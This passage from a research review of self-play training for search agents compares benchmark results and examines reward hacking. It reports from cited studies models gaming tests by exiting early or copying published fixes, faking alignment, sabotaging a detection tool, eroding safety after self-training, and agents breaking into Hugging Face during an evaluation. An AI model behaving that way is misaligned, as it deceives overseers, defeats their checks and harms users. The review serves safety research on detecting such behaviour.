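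*CompassPlay* showed that a correction based on wording can be effective against near copies of a theorem. For search agents, there is better evidence for providing starting material, since removing Dr. Zero's starting document lowered its score more than any other change.

### Plateaus and token errors

Training can also stop helping without any collapse. The table shows Dr. Zero's average score after each round.

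| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.304 | 0.319 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.366 | 0.372 | 0.360 |

Yue and colleagues found that further rounds brought little or no improvement, and longer rounds didn't help either. Doubling the first round to 100 steps left the smaller model's score almost unchanged, at 0.302.

Training also stalls in Tool-R0, but in the smaller models. Over five rounds, these usually peaked around the third, while the 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the end. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that a small model reaches the limit of its knowledge sooner, at which point the generator and solver have adapted to each other and neither pushes the other to improve. That can't explain why Dr. Zero's larger model stopped improving first.

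Training may also stall or collapse because errors build up in the labels models produce for themselves. Yu and colleagues trained two mathematics models on answers the models had labelled themselves. By the third round, the smaller model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. Later rounds added little or made the models worse, which Yu and colleagues attribute to these errors.

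Dr. Zero's most common training failure came from inconsistent token IDs, the numbers that represent tokens inside the model. This can happen when a program turns the model's output into text, adds search results and converts everything back into tokens. For example, the model may have written "Francisco" as two tokens, which the conversion may turn into one. The update then changes the probability of a token the model never chose. These errors can make training fail even if every question and reward is sound, so they are a software fault, not reward hacking.

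The larger model had this problem more often, including while its proposer was training in the third round. That makes its drop from 0.372 to 0.360 hard to interpret. Much of the drop came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the score fell by 0.028, four times the standard deviation that Yue and colleagues measured across repeated experiments. The decline is therefore probably real, but the token errors may have caused it, rather than a limit of self-play. Repeating the third round with the original token IDs kept throughout would help distinguish the two explanations.

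## What the benchmark results show

Search-R1, the agent that most self-play papers use for comparison, was trained on questions that people wrote. At 7 billion parameters, it has three different published averages on the same seven benchmarks. On a 100-point scale, Jin and colleagues reported 43.1 for one of their own runs, Yue and colleagues list 38.4 for a version trained from an instruction-tuned model, and Lu and colleagues measured 53.9. The first two averages use exact match, while the third uses a judge's scores on at most 500 questions sampled from each benchmark.

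Scores can be compared only when they come from the same set-up, so Search Self-play's 49.5 and Dr. Zero's 0.372 (37.2 on the same scale) don't show which method is better.

### Search Self-play from nine starting points

Lu and colleagues applied Search Self-play to nine models. The table shows average judged accuracy on the seven benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
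| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 22.3 | 48.7 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5 | 49.5 | 8.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 36.7 | 46.3 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.5 | 56.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 54.8 | 56.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 55.1 | 58.5 | 3.4 |
| ZeroSearch-7B | 43.6 | 45.9 | 2.3 |
| R-Search-7B | 52.8 | 54.6 | 1.8 |
| Search-R1-7B | 53.9 | 55.7 | 1.8 |

Much of the base model's 26.4-point gain probably came from learning to use the format and the search tool. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may fail to put its query between the right tags, or to stop and answer when it has found what it needs. Before self-play, the base model scored 33.2 on TriviaQA and the instruction-tuned version scored 64.0, although both had the same pretraining. After self-play, the two models' averages were less than a point apart. So about 19 of the 26 points brought the base model up to the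 instruction-tuned model's starting average, and the other 7 are close to what the instruction-tuned model gained.

The run that padded its batches with dummy questions supports the same conclusion. In that run, the base model still reached 41.4, almost exactly the untrained instruction-tuned model's score.

The last three rows start from agents that had already been trained to search, so they had less of this basic skill left to learn. Their gains are only about two points, and each average has a standard error of about one point. But across nine models and seven benchmarks, all 63 scores went up, which would be very unlikely if self-play had no effect. The table has no control in which Search-R1 trains for the same number of extra steps on its original questions, so some of its 1.8 points could come from extra training of any kind. This is less likely because Lu and colleagues started from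 the best checkpoint that Search-R1's developers reported.

The table also shows that training on human questions produced higher scores than self-play alone, though Lu and colleagues don't emphasize this. Search-R1-7B, which was trained on human questions, scored 53.9 before any self-play, while self-play alone brought the same base model to 48.7. Search-R1's training questions came from NQ and HotpotQA, which gives it an advantage on those two benchmarks, but it still leads by 52.5 to 46.8 without them. In this set-up, self-generated questions helped when added to human ones but worked less well as a replacement.

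### Dr. Zero against supervised agents

Yue and colleagues go further and claim that an agent trained without human questions or answers can match a supervised one. The table gives average exact-match scores. In the RAG rows, an untrained model receives retrieved passages along with the question.

| Model and method | Single-hop | Multi-hop | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, RAG | 0.426 | 0.152 | 0.270 |
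| 3B, Search-R1 | 0.408 | 0.266 | 0.327 |
| 3B, Dr. Zero | 0.467 | 0.220 | 0.326 |
| 7B, RAG | 0.442 | 0.200 | 0.304 |
| 7B, Search-R1 | 0.469 | 0.321 | 0.384 |
| 7B, Dr. Zero | 0.477 | 0.293 | 0.372 |

The overall averages are close, but the smaller Dr. Zero agent matches Search-R1 only because its higher scores on single-hop questions offset its lower scores on multi-hop ones. On Bamboogle it scored 0.200 against Search-R1's 0.315, a difference of about 14 questions. The larger agent's clearest weakness is MuSiQue, where it scored 0.104 against 0.168, a gap too large to be due to chance on a benchmark of 2,417 questions.

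The result also depends on which Search-R1 run is used as the baseline. The one in this table started from the same instruction-tuned models as Dr. Zero, so the comparison is fair. But Jin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter run scored 0.431, which shows that supervised training could do considerably better at that size than this baseline.

The two earlier self-play methods that Yue and colleagues equipped with search did much worse than Dr. Zero. With the 3-billion-parameter model, Self-Questioning Language Models averaged 0.233 and R-Zero 0.256, both also well below RAG, which involves no training. Either these methods transfer badly to search or the adapted versions weren't well tuned, so beating them is weak evidence for Dr. Zero. The paper gives Dr. Zero's multi-hop advantage over R-Zero as 83.3%, which is the average of the percentage gains on four benchmarks. Comparing the average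 scores, 0.220 and 0.130, gives about 70%.

### Dr. Zero's revised claims

The January 2026 version of the paper says that Dr. Zero works without any training data, that the results prove complex reasoning and search can emerge "solely through self-evolution", and that Dr. Zero beats supervised baselines by up to 14.1% on complex benchmarks. The 14.1% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own results. Dr. Zero's only win over Search-R1 on a multi-hop benchmark, at either model size, was by 6.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA with the larger model.

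The July 2026 version uses narrower wording in places. It describes self-evolution without *curated question-answer* training data, which is more accurate because the method starts from Wikipedia passages. It also specifies that "diversity" means the range of hop counts in the questions, not their subjects or wording.

The July version also gives means and standard deviations from repeated experiments. The means average 0.323 for the smaller model and 0.369 for the larger one, slightly below the headline scores. Yue and colleagues mark the smaller model's lead over Search-R1 as statistically significant on the single-hop benchmarks, but the larger model's only on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a 7.67% lead. They still conclude that Dr. Zero can match or exceed supervised agents. This is true on some benchmarks, but on MuSiQue the larger model averaged 0.112 (standard deviation 0.006), far below Search-R1's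 0.168.

### SearchMaster on harder questions

Tan and colleagues tested SearchMaster on much harder questions, with GPT-5 as the judge. All the benchmarks except BrowseComp-Plus use the live web.

| Benchmark | Questions | 9B before | 9B after | 27B before | 27B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 30.12 | 60.24 | 54.46 | 72.29 |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 20.93 | 28.75 | 26.46 | 41.94 |
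| GAIA | 103 | 50.49 | 57.28 | 58.25 | 75.73 |
| SEAL-0 | 111 | 26.13 | 35.14 | 30.63 | 38.34 |
| WebWalkerQA | 680 | 41.47 | 59.71 | 63.68 | 66.91 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 100 | 60.00 | 68.00 | 74.00 | 80.00 |
| Average | | 38.19 | 51.52 | 51.25 | 62.54 |

Tan and colleagues report that the untrained 9-billion-parameter model already made valid tool calls but searched ineffectively, so learning the tool-call format can't explain much of the improvement from training.

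Their ablation with that model shows where the improvement on BrowseComp-Plus came from. Its naive version keeps SearchMaster's filters but rewards the proposer with R-Zero's formula.

| Version | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 830 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.12% | 250 |
| Naive self-play | 45.18% | 375 |
| Naive, with evidence chain | 53.25% | 442 |
| Naive, with depth reward | 52.89% | 439 |
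| Naive, with chain and depth reward | 57.71% | 479 |
| Full SearchMaster (adds over-opening penalty) | 60.24% | 500 |

Half the total gain came from naive self-play, before any of the three additions that distinguish SearchMaster. The evidence chain and the depth reward added 67 and 64 correct answers separately but only 104 together, so their benefits overlap. This makes sense because a question built from a longer chain usually takes more searches. Tan and colleagues tested the over-opening penalty only on top of the other two, so its effect in a simpler system is unknown.

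The live-web results are the best evidence that an agent can learn something general from its own questions. SearchMaster trained entirely on an offline collection, yet its average on the five live benchmarks rose by about 10 points for both model sizes. The gains on BrowseComp are well outside the margin of error, but some of the others could be chance. These include the two models' gains of eight and six questions out of 100 on XBench-DeepSearch and the larger model's 3.2-point gain on WebWalkerQA.

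The gains on BrowseComp-Plus were larger, at 30 and 18 points. Its documents come from a different source than the training collection, but Tan and colleagues used the same retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, in training and in this test, so SearchMaster had already been trained to write queries for it.

The comparison with commercial systems depends on the benchmark. The 27-billion-parameter agent outscored GPT-5 at its high setting on BrowseComp-Plus, 72.29 to 70.12, but trailed it on the live-web BrowseComp, 41.94 to 54.90. Tan and colleagues took the scores for outside systems from other papers, and the commercial models they list all date from 2025.

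### Improvements on the first two methods

For four later methods, the baseline is mostly Search Self-play or Dr. Zero. All scores in the table are on a scale of 100, but only the two scores in each row can be compared with each other.

| Method | Model | Scorer | Baseline | Baseline's score | Method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-graph paths | Qwen3-8B | Judge | Search Self-play | 54.9 | 56.1 |
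| SESA | Qwen3-4B | Judge | Search Self-play | 53.9 | 56.2 |
| π-Play | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Exact match | Dr. Zero | 38.0 | 39.6 |
| Dr. Free | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Exact match | Dr. Zero | 32.6 | 37.5 |
| Dr. Free | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Exact match | Dr. Zero | 37.2 | 40.1 |

Dr. Free gained the most and, unlike Dr. Zero, scored above the Search-R1 averages that Yue and colleagues list (32.7 and 38.4). The gains from π-Play and SESA shrink when Bamboogle is excluded, as did the measured effects of removing the teacher and the stored skills.

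### When other teams ran the methods

These later papers also provide some independent replication, because most of the teams had to train models with the older methods themselves. Wu and colleagues, who developed the knowledge-graph method, used ordinary Search Self-play to train four models that Lu and colleagues had also used.

| Model after Search Self-play | Original result | Wu and colleagues' result |
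|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.5 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3 | 54.9 |
| Search-R1-7B | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 56.9 | 54.2 |

The reproduced scores are 1.3 to 2.7 points lower than the originals, but a different judge graded them, so the gain from training is a better comparison. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were close, at 1.9 points in the reproduction and 2.1 in the original.

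The replication results for Dr. Zero are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues report its scores on three Qwen3 models. Yue and colleagues used only Qwen2.5, so the Qwen3 scores appear to come from new training runs. The table shows averages calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Search-R1 | Self-Questioning with search | Dr. Zero | π-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.2 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 35.7 |
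| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0 | 35.7 | 38.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7 | 35.5 | 39.3 | 40.0 |

Dr. Zero again matched or beat Search-R1, which supports the main claim, but its large lead over Self-Questioning Language Models disappeared on Qwen3-4B. The older method apparently needed a better starting model or better tuning than it had in the original comparison. Search-R1 may have been undertrained here as well, since it did worse with the 8-billion-parameter model than with the smaller instruction-tuned one.

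Teams have little reason to tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own, so their replications are more convincing when they confirm an older method's gains than when they show a new method beating it.

### What "without supervision" leaves out

None of these methods trains on human-written questions during self-play, which saves the work of writing them. But the papers' broader phrases, such as "without any supervision" and "zero training data", obscure differences in what else goes into training.

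| Method | Supplied by people | Supplied by another model |
|---|---|---|
| Search Self-play | 50,000 answers from existing datasets | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct checks the questions |
| Dr. Zero, π-Play | No questions or answers | None |
| SearchMaster | No questions or answers | None |
| Dr. Free | Facts from Wikidata | None |
| Knowledge-graph paths | Facts from Wikidata | DeepSeek-V3.2 chooses the links |
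| SESA | 15 handwritten skills | DeepSeek-v4-pro writes new skills |

Search Self-play's claim is the weakest, because the answers and the default verifier come from outside the model being trained. Three of the nine starting models had also already learned to search.

Dr. Zero, π-Play and SearchMaster fit their descriptions much better, but they too depend on earlier human work. Dr. Zero starts from Wikipedia articles, which people wrote, and SearchMaster uses 15 million documents that another research team assembled for training search agents. Yue and colleagues start from instruction-tuned models, whose developers had already taught them to follow directions and, in many cases, to call tools. The self-play run from Qwen2.5-7B-Base is the clearest test of a model without that preparation, and most of its gain only made up for the missing preparation.

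Human-written benchmark answers can also influence a method without entering the training data, when researchers use benchmark scores to choose which version to present as the main result. Yue and colleagues present the larger Dr. Zero model after its second round, when it scored best on the benchmarks. Lu and colleagues also chose the number of unrelated documents in their reading test by benchmark score. Choosing on a separate set of questions would avoid the resulting bias, but it would still require human answers.

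### Memory, familiar documents and compute

Most of the seven standard benchmarks are older than the models, so a model may have seen their questions and answers in its original training. When Yue and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model without a search tool, it answered 40.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 3.1% of MuSiQue questions. A high TriviaQA score is therefore weaker evidence of search ability than a high MuSiQue score. Memorized answers alone can't explain why a model scores higher after self-play than before, but self-play could make it better at recalling them. Repeating the no-search test after self-play would show how much recall had improved.

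Self-play adds another kind of overlap between training and testing. Search Self-play and Dr. Zero train and test on the same copy of Wikipedia with the same retriever, E5. A proposer that starts from random passages could easily write a question that is also in PopQA, because both ask for simple facts about Wikipedia subjects. The proposer never sees the test, so this isn't cheating, but the scores then measure skill on a collection the agent has already searched in training. Comparing the generated questions with the test questions would show how common such matches are.

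Compute is harder to match. Yue and colleagues point out that Dr. Zero trains each model for 150 steps, far fewer than Search-R1's 500. But Dr. Zero trains two models, and training the proposer also requires solver attempts. With the smaller model, each round takes 4.2 hours to train the proposer and about 3 to train the solver, so three rounds on eight H100 GPUs take roughly 170 GPU-hours, not counting the time to generate the solver's questions. A fair comparison would give Search-R1 the same number of GPU-hours.

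Tan and colleagues give every version in their ablation the same training budget. If that means the same number of iterations, the versions with the depth reward probably still used more compute, because their questions took more searches to answer. Some of the benefit of deeper questions could then come from more practice. SearchMaster also uses a lot of compute for its size. It learned from only 1,280 starting documents, but at up to 72 rollouts per document, it could have generated about 92,000 rollouts, of which 20,480 were used in the updates.

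### Whether a rising score rules out reward hacking

The proposer can't change a benchmark's questions or answer key, so a rise in the solver's score usually means the solver has learned something useful, and it rules out total collapse. But the score can rise even with a lot of reward hacking during training.

One reason is that bad questions can still teach basic skills to a poor searcher. Even without the reading test, Search Self-play's average rose slightly. The solver gained seven more points with the test than without it. Those points were lost to the hacking, and nobody could have seen the loss from the first run alone.

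Average scores can also hide reward hacking. In Qian and colleagues' reproduction of Dr. Zero, the 3-billion-parameter proposer almost never searched before writing a supposedly multi-hop question. If the original run was similar, its solver mostly practised simple lookups. That would fit the original benchmark results, in which Dr. Zero led Search-R1 by 0.059 on single-hop questions and trailed it by 0.046 on multi-hop ones, while their overall averages were nearly equal.

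Some bad habits don't lower benchmark scores. A solver rewarded for lucky guesses on questions like "Temptations singer" may learn to guess whenever it can't find enough evidence. These benchmarks give a wrong answer the same score as no answer, so guessing can raise the solver's score but can't lower it. A judge that favors certain wording can add to the problem. Lu and colleagues graded every model with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so when they trained that model, the untrained version graded its answers. That might have helped the 32-billion-parameter model gain more than the 14-billion-parameter one.

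Detecting reward hacking requires checking the training data as well as the final score. A person or an independent model could check a random sample of accepted questions at several points in training. The solver's reward could then be compared with its accuracy on the sampled questions whose recorded answers are correct. In Pu and colleagues' experiments with a leaky gate, the same comparison exposed a problem that hardly affected the test score.

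## Whether exploits learned in training carry over to deployed agents

If the proposer fills the training set with bad questions, the solver learns less and answers fewer questions correctly once deployed, but it doesn't look for ways to cheat. It would be more serious if training taught the model to seek reward by improper means, so that it looked for ways to cheat in settings it had never trained on.

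Narrow habits fall between these two outcomes. A solver that opened too many documents in training will probably do the same once deployed, and one that earned rewards for lucky guesses on "Temptations singer" may keep guessing. SearchMaster's better search skills carried over from an offline collection to the live web, and bad habits could too. But a habit of guessing is not evidence that a model pursues reward for its own sake.

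Whether an exploit carries over also depends on which role learned it. The proposer learns most exploits, such as asking who is the earliest-born of five people it doesn't name. Dr. Zero's proposer is a separate model, which its developers can discard after training. Search Self-play and SearchMaster use the same weights for both roles and change only the prompt, so the model that answers users' questions also learned to write unfair ones.

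### No direct test on search agents

Apparently no one has published a test of whether a search agent trained on its own questions later exploits rewards elsewhere. Lu and colleagues write that their reading test prevents hacking, but that claim concerns the game during training. They evaluated the finished agents for accuracy. Yue and colleagues leave to future work protection against reward hacking and against bias amplification, in which a loop exaggerates its early biases.

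A direct test would be fairly easy to set up, because Lu and colleagues have already trained one model with the reading test and one without it. Researchers could give both models questions that are slow to answer by honest search, and include a document marked as the examiner's answer key in the collection. If the model trained without the reading test opened the key more often, that would suggest the exploits had generalized. Testing an agent trained on human-written questions would show how often this happens without self-play.

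### Safety after self-training

The closest measurements come from other kinds of agent, and most concern harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested three systems before and after the systems trained on tasks they had generated themselves.

| System | Training tasks | Safety test | Change after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python puzzles | Harmful requests, including 400 from a set called HarmBench | Fewer safe responses |
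| AgentGen | Planning tasks in generated environments | 2,000 tasks for agents with tools | Fewer safe responses |
| SEAgent | Computer tasks that target its recent failures | 140 risky computer tasks | More unsafe intentions in most risk categories |

After training, SEAgent carried out some harmful instructions it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing websites. To see how such changes develop, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero's training for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them every 10 steps. The models' safety declined gradually throughout.

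This decline is a different problem from reward hacking. It happened even when the generated data contained nothing explicitly unsafe, and Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is shallow and that later training easily weakens it. Their main experiments lack a model trained for equally long on human-written tasks, so they can't show that self-generated tasks caused the decline. Absolute Zero started from base models, which may give incoherent replies to harmful requests. A judge would probably count these as safe, so some of the decline in Absolute Zero's models could simply mean that they had become better at answering.

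A short round of safety training only partly repaired the damage in one Absolute Zero model. The model's safe rate rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, a gain of 13 safe responses on a test of 400 requests, but remained below its level before self-training.

But self-play doesn't have to make a model less safe. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses it to make a model more resistant to harmful prompts. One version, trained with one safety judge, improved on 8 of 11 measures when scored by a judge from a different model family, so it had not merely learned to score well with its training judge. The decline in the other three systems may come more from what they practised than from self-play itself.

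### Reward hacking from stored experience

Shao and colleagues also found reward hacking in agents whose weights didn't change. They built 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent received records of three past successes and three past failures before handling a new request. In one medical case, the records favoured reassurance, and the agent suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

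Across seven models, the agents behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so without the records. Telling the agents to treat the records as references instead of rules lowered the rate to 51.4%. Shao and colleagues wrote the records by hand, which probably made them encourage unsafe behavior more than usual. But they saw the same thing in a simulated service agent that built up its own memory. It behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating, then started offering refunds whatever the request.

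SESA is the search agent most exposed to this problem, because any stored advice that fits the proposer's mistakes could reach a deployed agent. Switching off the skill bank would remove the written advice, but anything the solver had already learned would remain in its weights.

### Absolute Zero's alarming output

Zhao and colleagues report that a version of Absolute Zero based on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which they call the "uh-oh moment". Yu and colleagues quote an example in which the model's stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

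This is weak evidence of a dangerous goal. A proposer is meant to write puzzles that another model gets wrong, so the sentence may be an overdramatic description of the task. Zhao and colleagues call for more work on safety-aware training. They report that such reasoning appeared "occasionally", which leaves unclear how common it was and whether the same model produced it before self-play. Yu and colleagues warn that self-play could reinforce such patterns from one round to the next, but they don't measure whether it does.

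### When cheating on code spreads to other behaviour

The strongest evidence that reward hacking can generalize comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through extra training documents or in the prompt, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program with a code that signals success before any test could fail.

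After the model learned to cheat on coding tests, it also behaved worse in unrelated situations. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent.

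Three remedies reduced misalignment beyond the cheating itself: preventing the cheating, using more varied situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable (inoculation prompting). With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%.

The success of inoculation suggests that the harm depends partly on whether the model treats the trick as forbidden, so the effect on search agents is hard to predict. A proposer that writes "Temptations singer" may just be careless. But the prompt requires a question with only one answer, so rewarding an ambiguous question also rewards ignoring instructions. An inoculating prompt might limit the effect on the model's later behaviour, but it would not improve the questions.

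Unlike a search proposer, Anthropic's model learned about the cheats in advance. But agents can also find shortcuts without learning about them first. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding agents that were supposed to repair a bug but copied the published fix instead. The developers then removed leftover patches, logs and compiled files that could reveal the solution. The boundary is less clear for a search agent, because its job is to find a page containing the answer, and it is cheating only if that page is something like a copy of the test rather than an encyclopedia entry.

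In a more serious case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. No published account appears to link their behaviour to training on tasks they generated themselves.

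### The case for concern

In a self-play loop, a model can learn from tasks that no person has read. SearchMaster allows up to 200 tool calls per rollout and generates tens of thousands of rollouts, far more than its developers could read. Acikgoz and colleagues also check Tool-R0's tasks automatically. Their program confirms that the correct tool is on the list, that the call includes every required detail, and that those details appear in the user's request. A current copy of the solver then rates how well the call fits the request, from 1 to 5. If the generator learns to write tasks that this copy overrates, every later check could miss the problem.

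The objective also changes as the solver improves. One exploit may stop earning reward while another starts to, so an inspection early in training is weak evidence of what the proposer does later. The refund example shows that behaviour can also change abruptly, so a single safety test at the start or end of training is a poor safeguard.

Finally, the harm from a learned exploit depends on the agent's tools. A search engine only returns text, but Tool-R0 applies a similar training loop to other kinds of software. If a solver learned to guess missing details, it would give a wrong answer as a search agent, but might buy the wrong ticket as a booking agent.

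### The case against

Today's search agents have few opportunities for misbehavior more serious than giving bad answers. The solver writes a short factual answer and can't edit the reference answer or the program that grades it. Its main exploits are guessing, hedging and choosing wording that the judge tends to score highly, all of which are much less serious than sabotaging a grader.

In training, these agents are also limited to searching stored collections of documents, so one that looked for the answer key would not find it. The models are small too, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of methods for adapting agents, warns that the risk of reward hacking grows with capability.

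The known exploits mostly make training worse, so a badly hacked run tends to produce a poor search agent that its developers are unlikely to release. Anthropic's case was different because the model still earned high rewards when it cheated. Developers also can't always rely on a disappointing benchmark result to reveal the hacking, as the experiments with leaky data gates showed.

For current search agents, the case against exploits carrying over to deployment is stronger than the case for it. But much of the case against depends on developers' current training choices, which could change. A larger model that trained on the live web and could also run code would have many more ways to cheat.

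### Who reads the generated tasks

So far, most monitoring has used one model to review samples of another's questions, as when Tan and colleagues used GLM-5 and Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o. These audits can reveal poor questions, but they weren't designed to catch a proposer exploiting the checks on its questions. People seem to have read mostly individual examples rather than systematically reviewing the questions that entered training.

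Models used as auditors also need clear criteria. Yu and colleagues tested whether models could pick the better response when length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead them. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right only 36% of the time without written criteria and 75% with them. The tests used general responses, not search questions, but a well-formatted evidence chain could similarly mislead an auditor.

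*Adaptation of Agentic AI* recommends that people check samples of the highest-reward rollouts. This suits a proposer-solver loop, since a successful exploit should be more common in those rollouts than in a random sample. Reading 200 questions at five minutes each would take about 17 hours. If an exploit appeared in 1% of them, reviewers would have about an 87% chance of seeing it at least once, though they might not recognize it.

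Yu and colleagues propose that the training program rescore random samples and hold back the whole batch if the new scores differ too much from the old ones. That could expose tampering with the judge, but rescoring with the same judge would repeat its ordinary mistakes. They also propose recording each item's origin, so that the program can block a contaminated source and return to an earlier version of the model. They haven't tested either proposal.

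Shao and colleagues recommend testing each update for safety before it goes live and keeping a way to restore the previous version. The safety test has to stay separate from the training objective. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an automated search that repeatedly modified the software around a coding agent. One version scored 100% for both working code and blocked attacks on the 30 tasks that guided the search. The original software's combined score was 46.7%. The developers concluded that the perfect score was an artifact, and they now judge security on tasks the search doesn't optimize.
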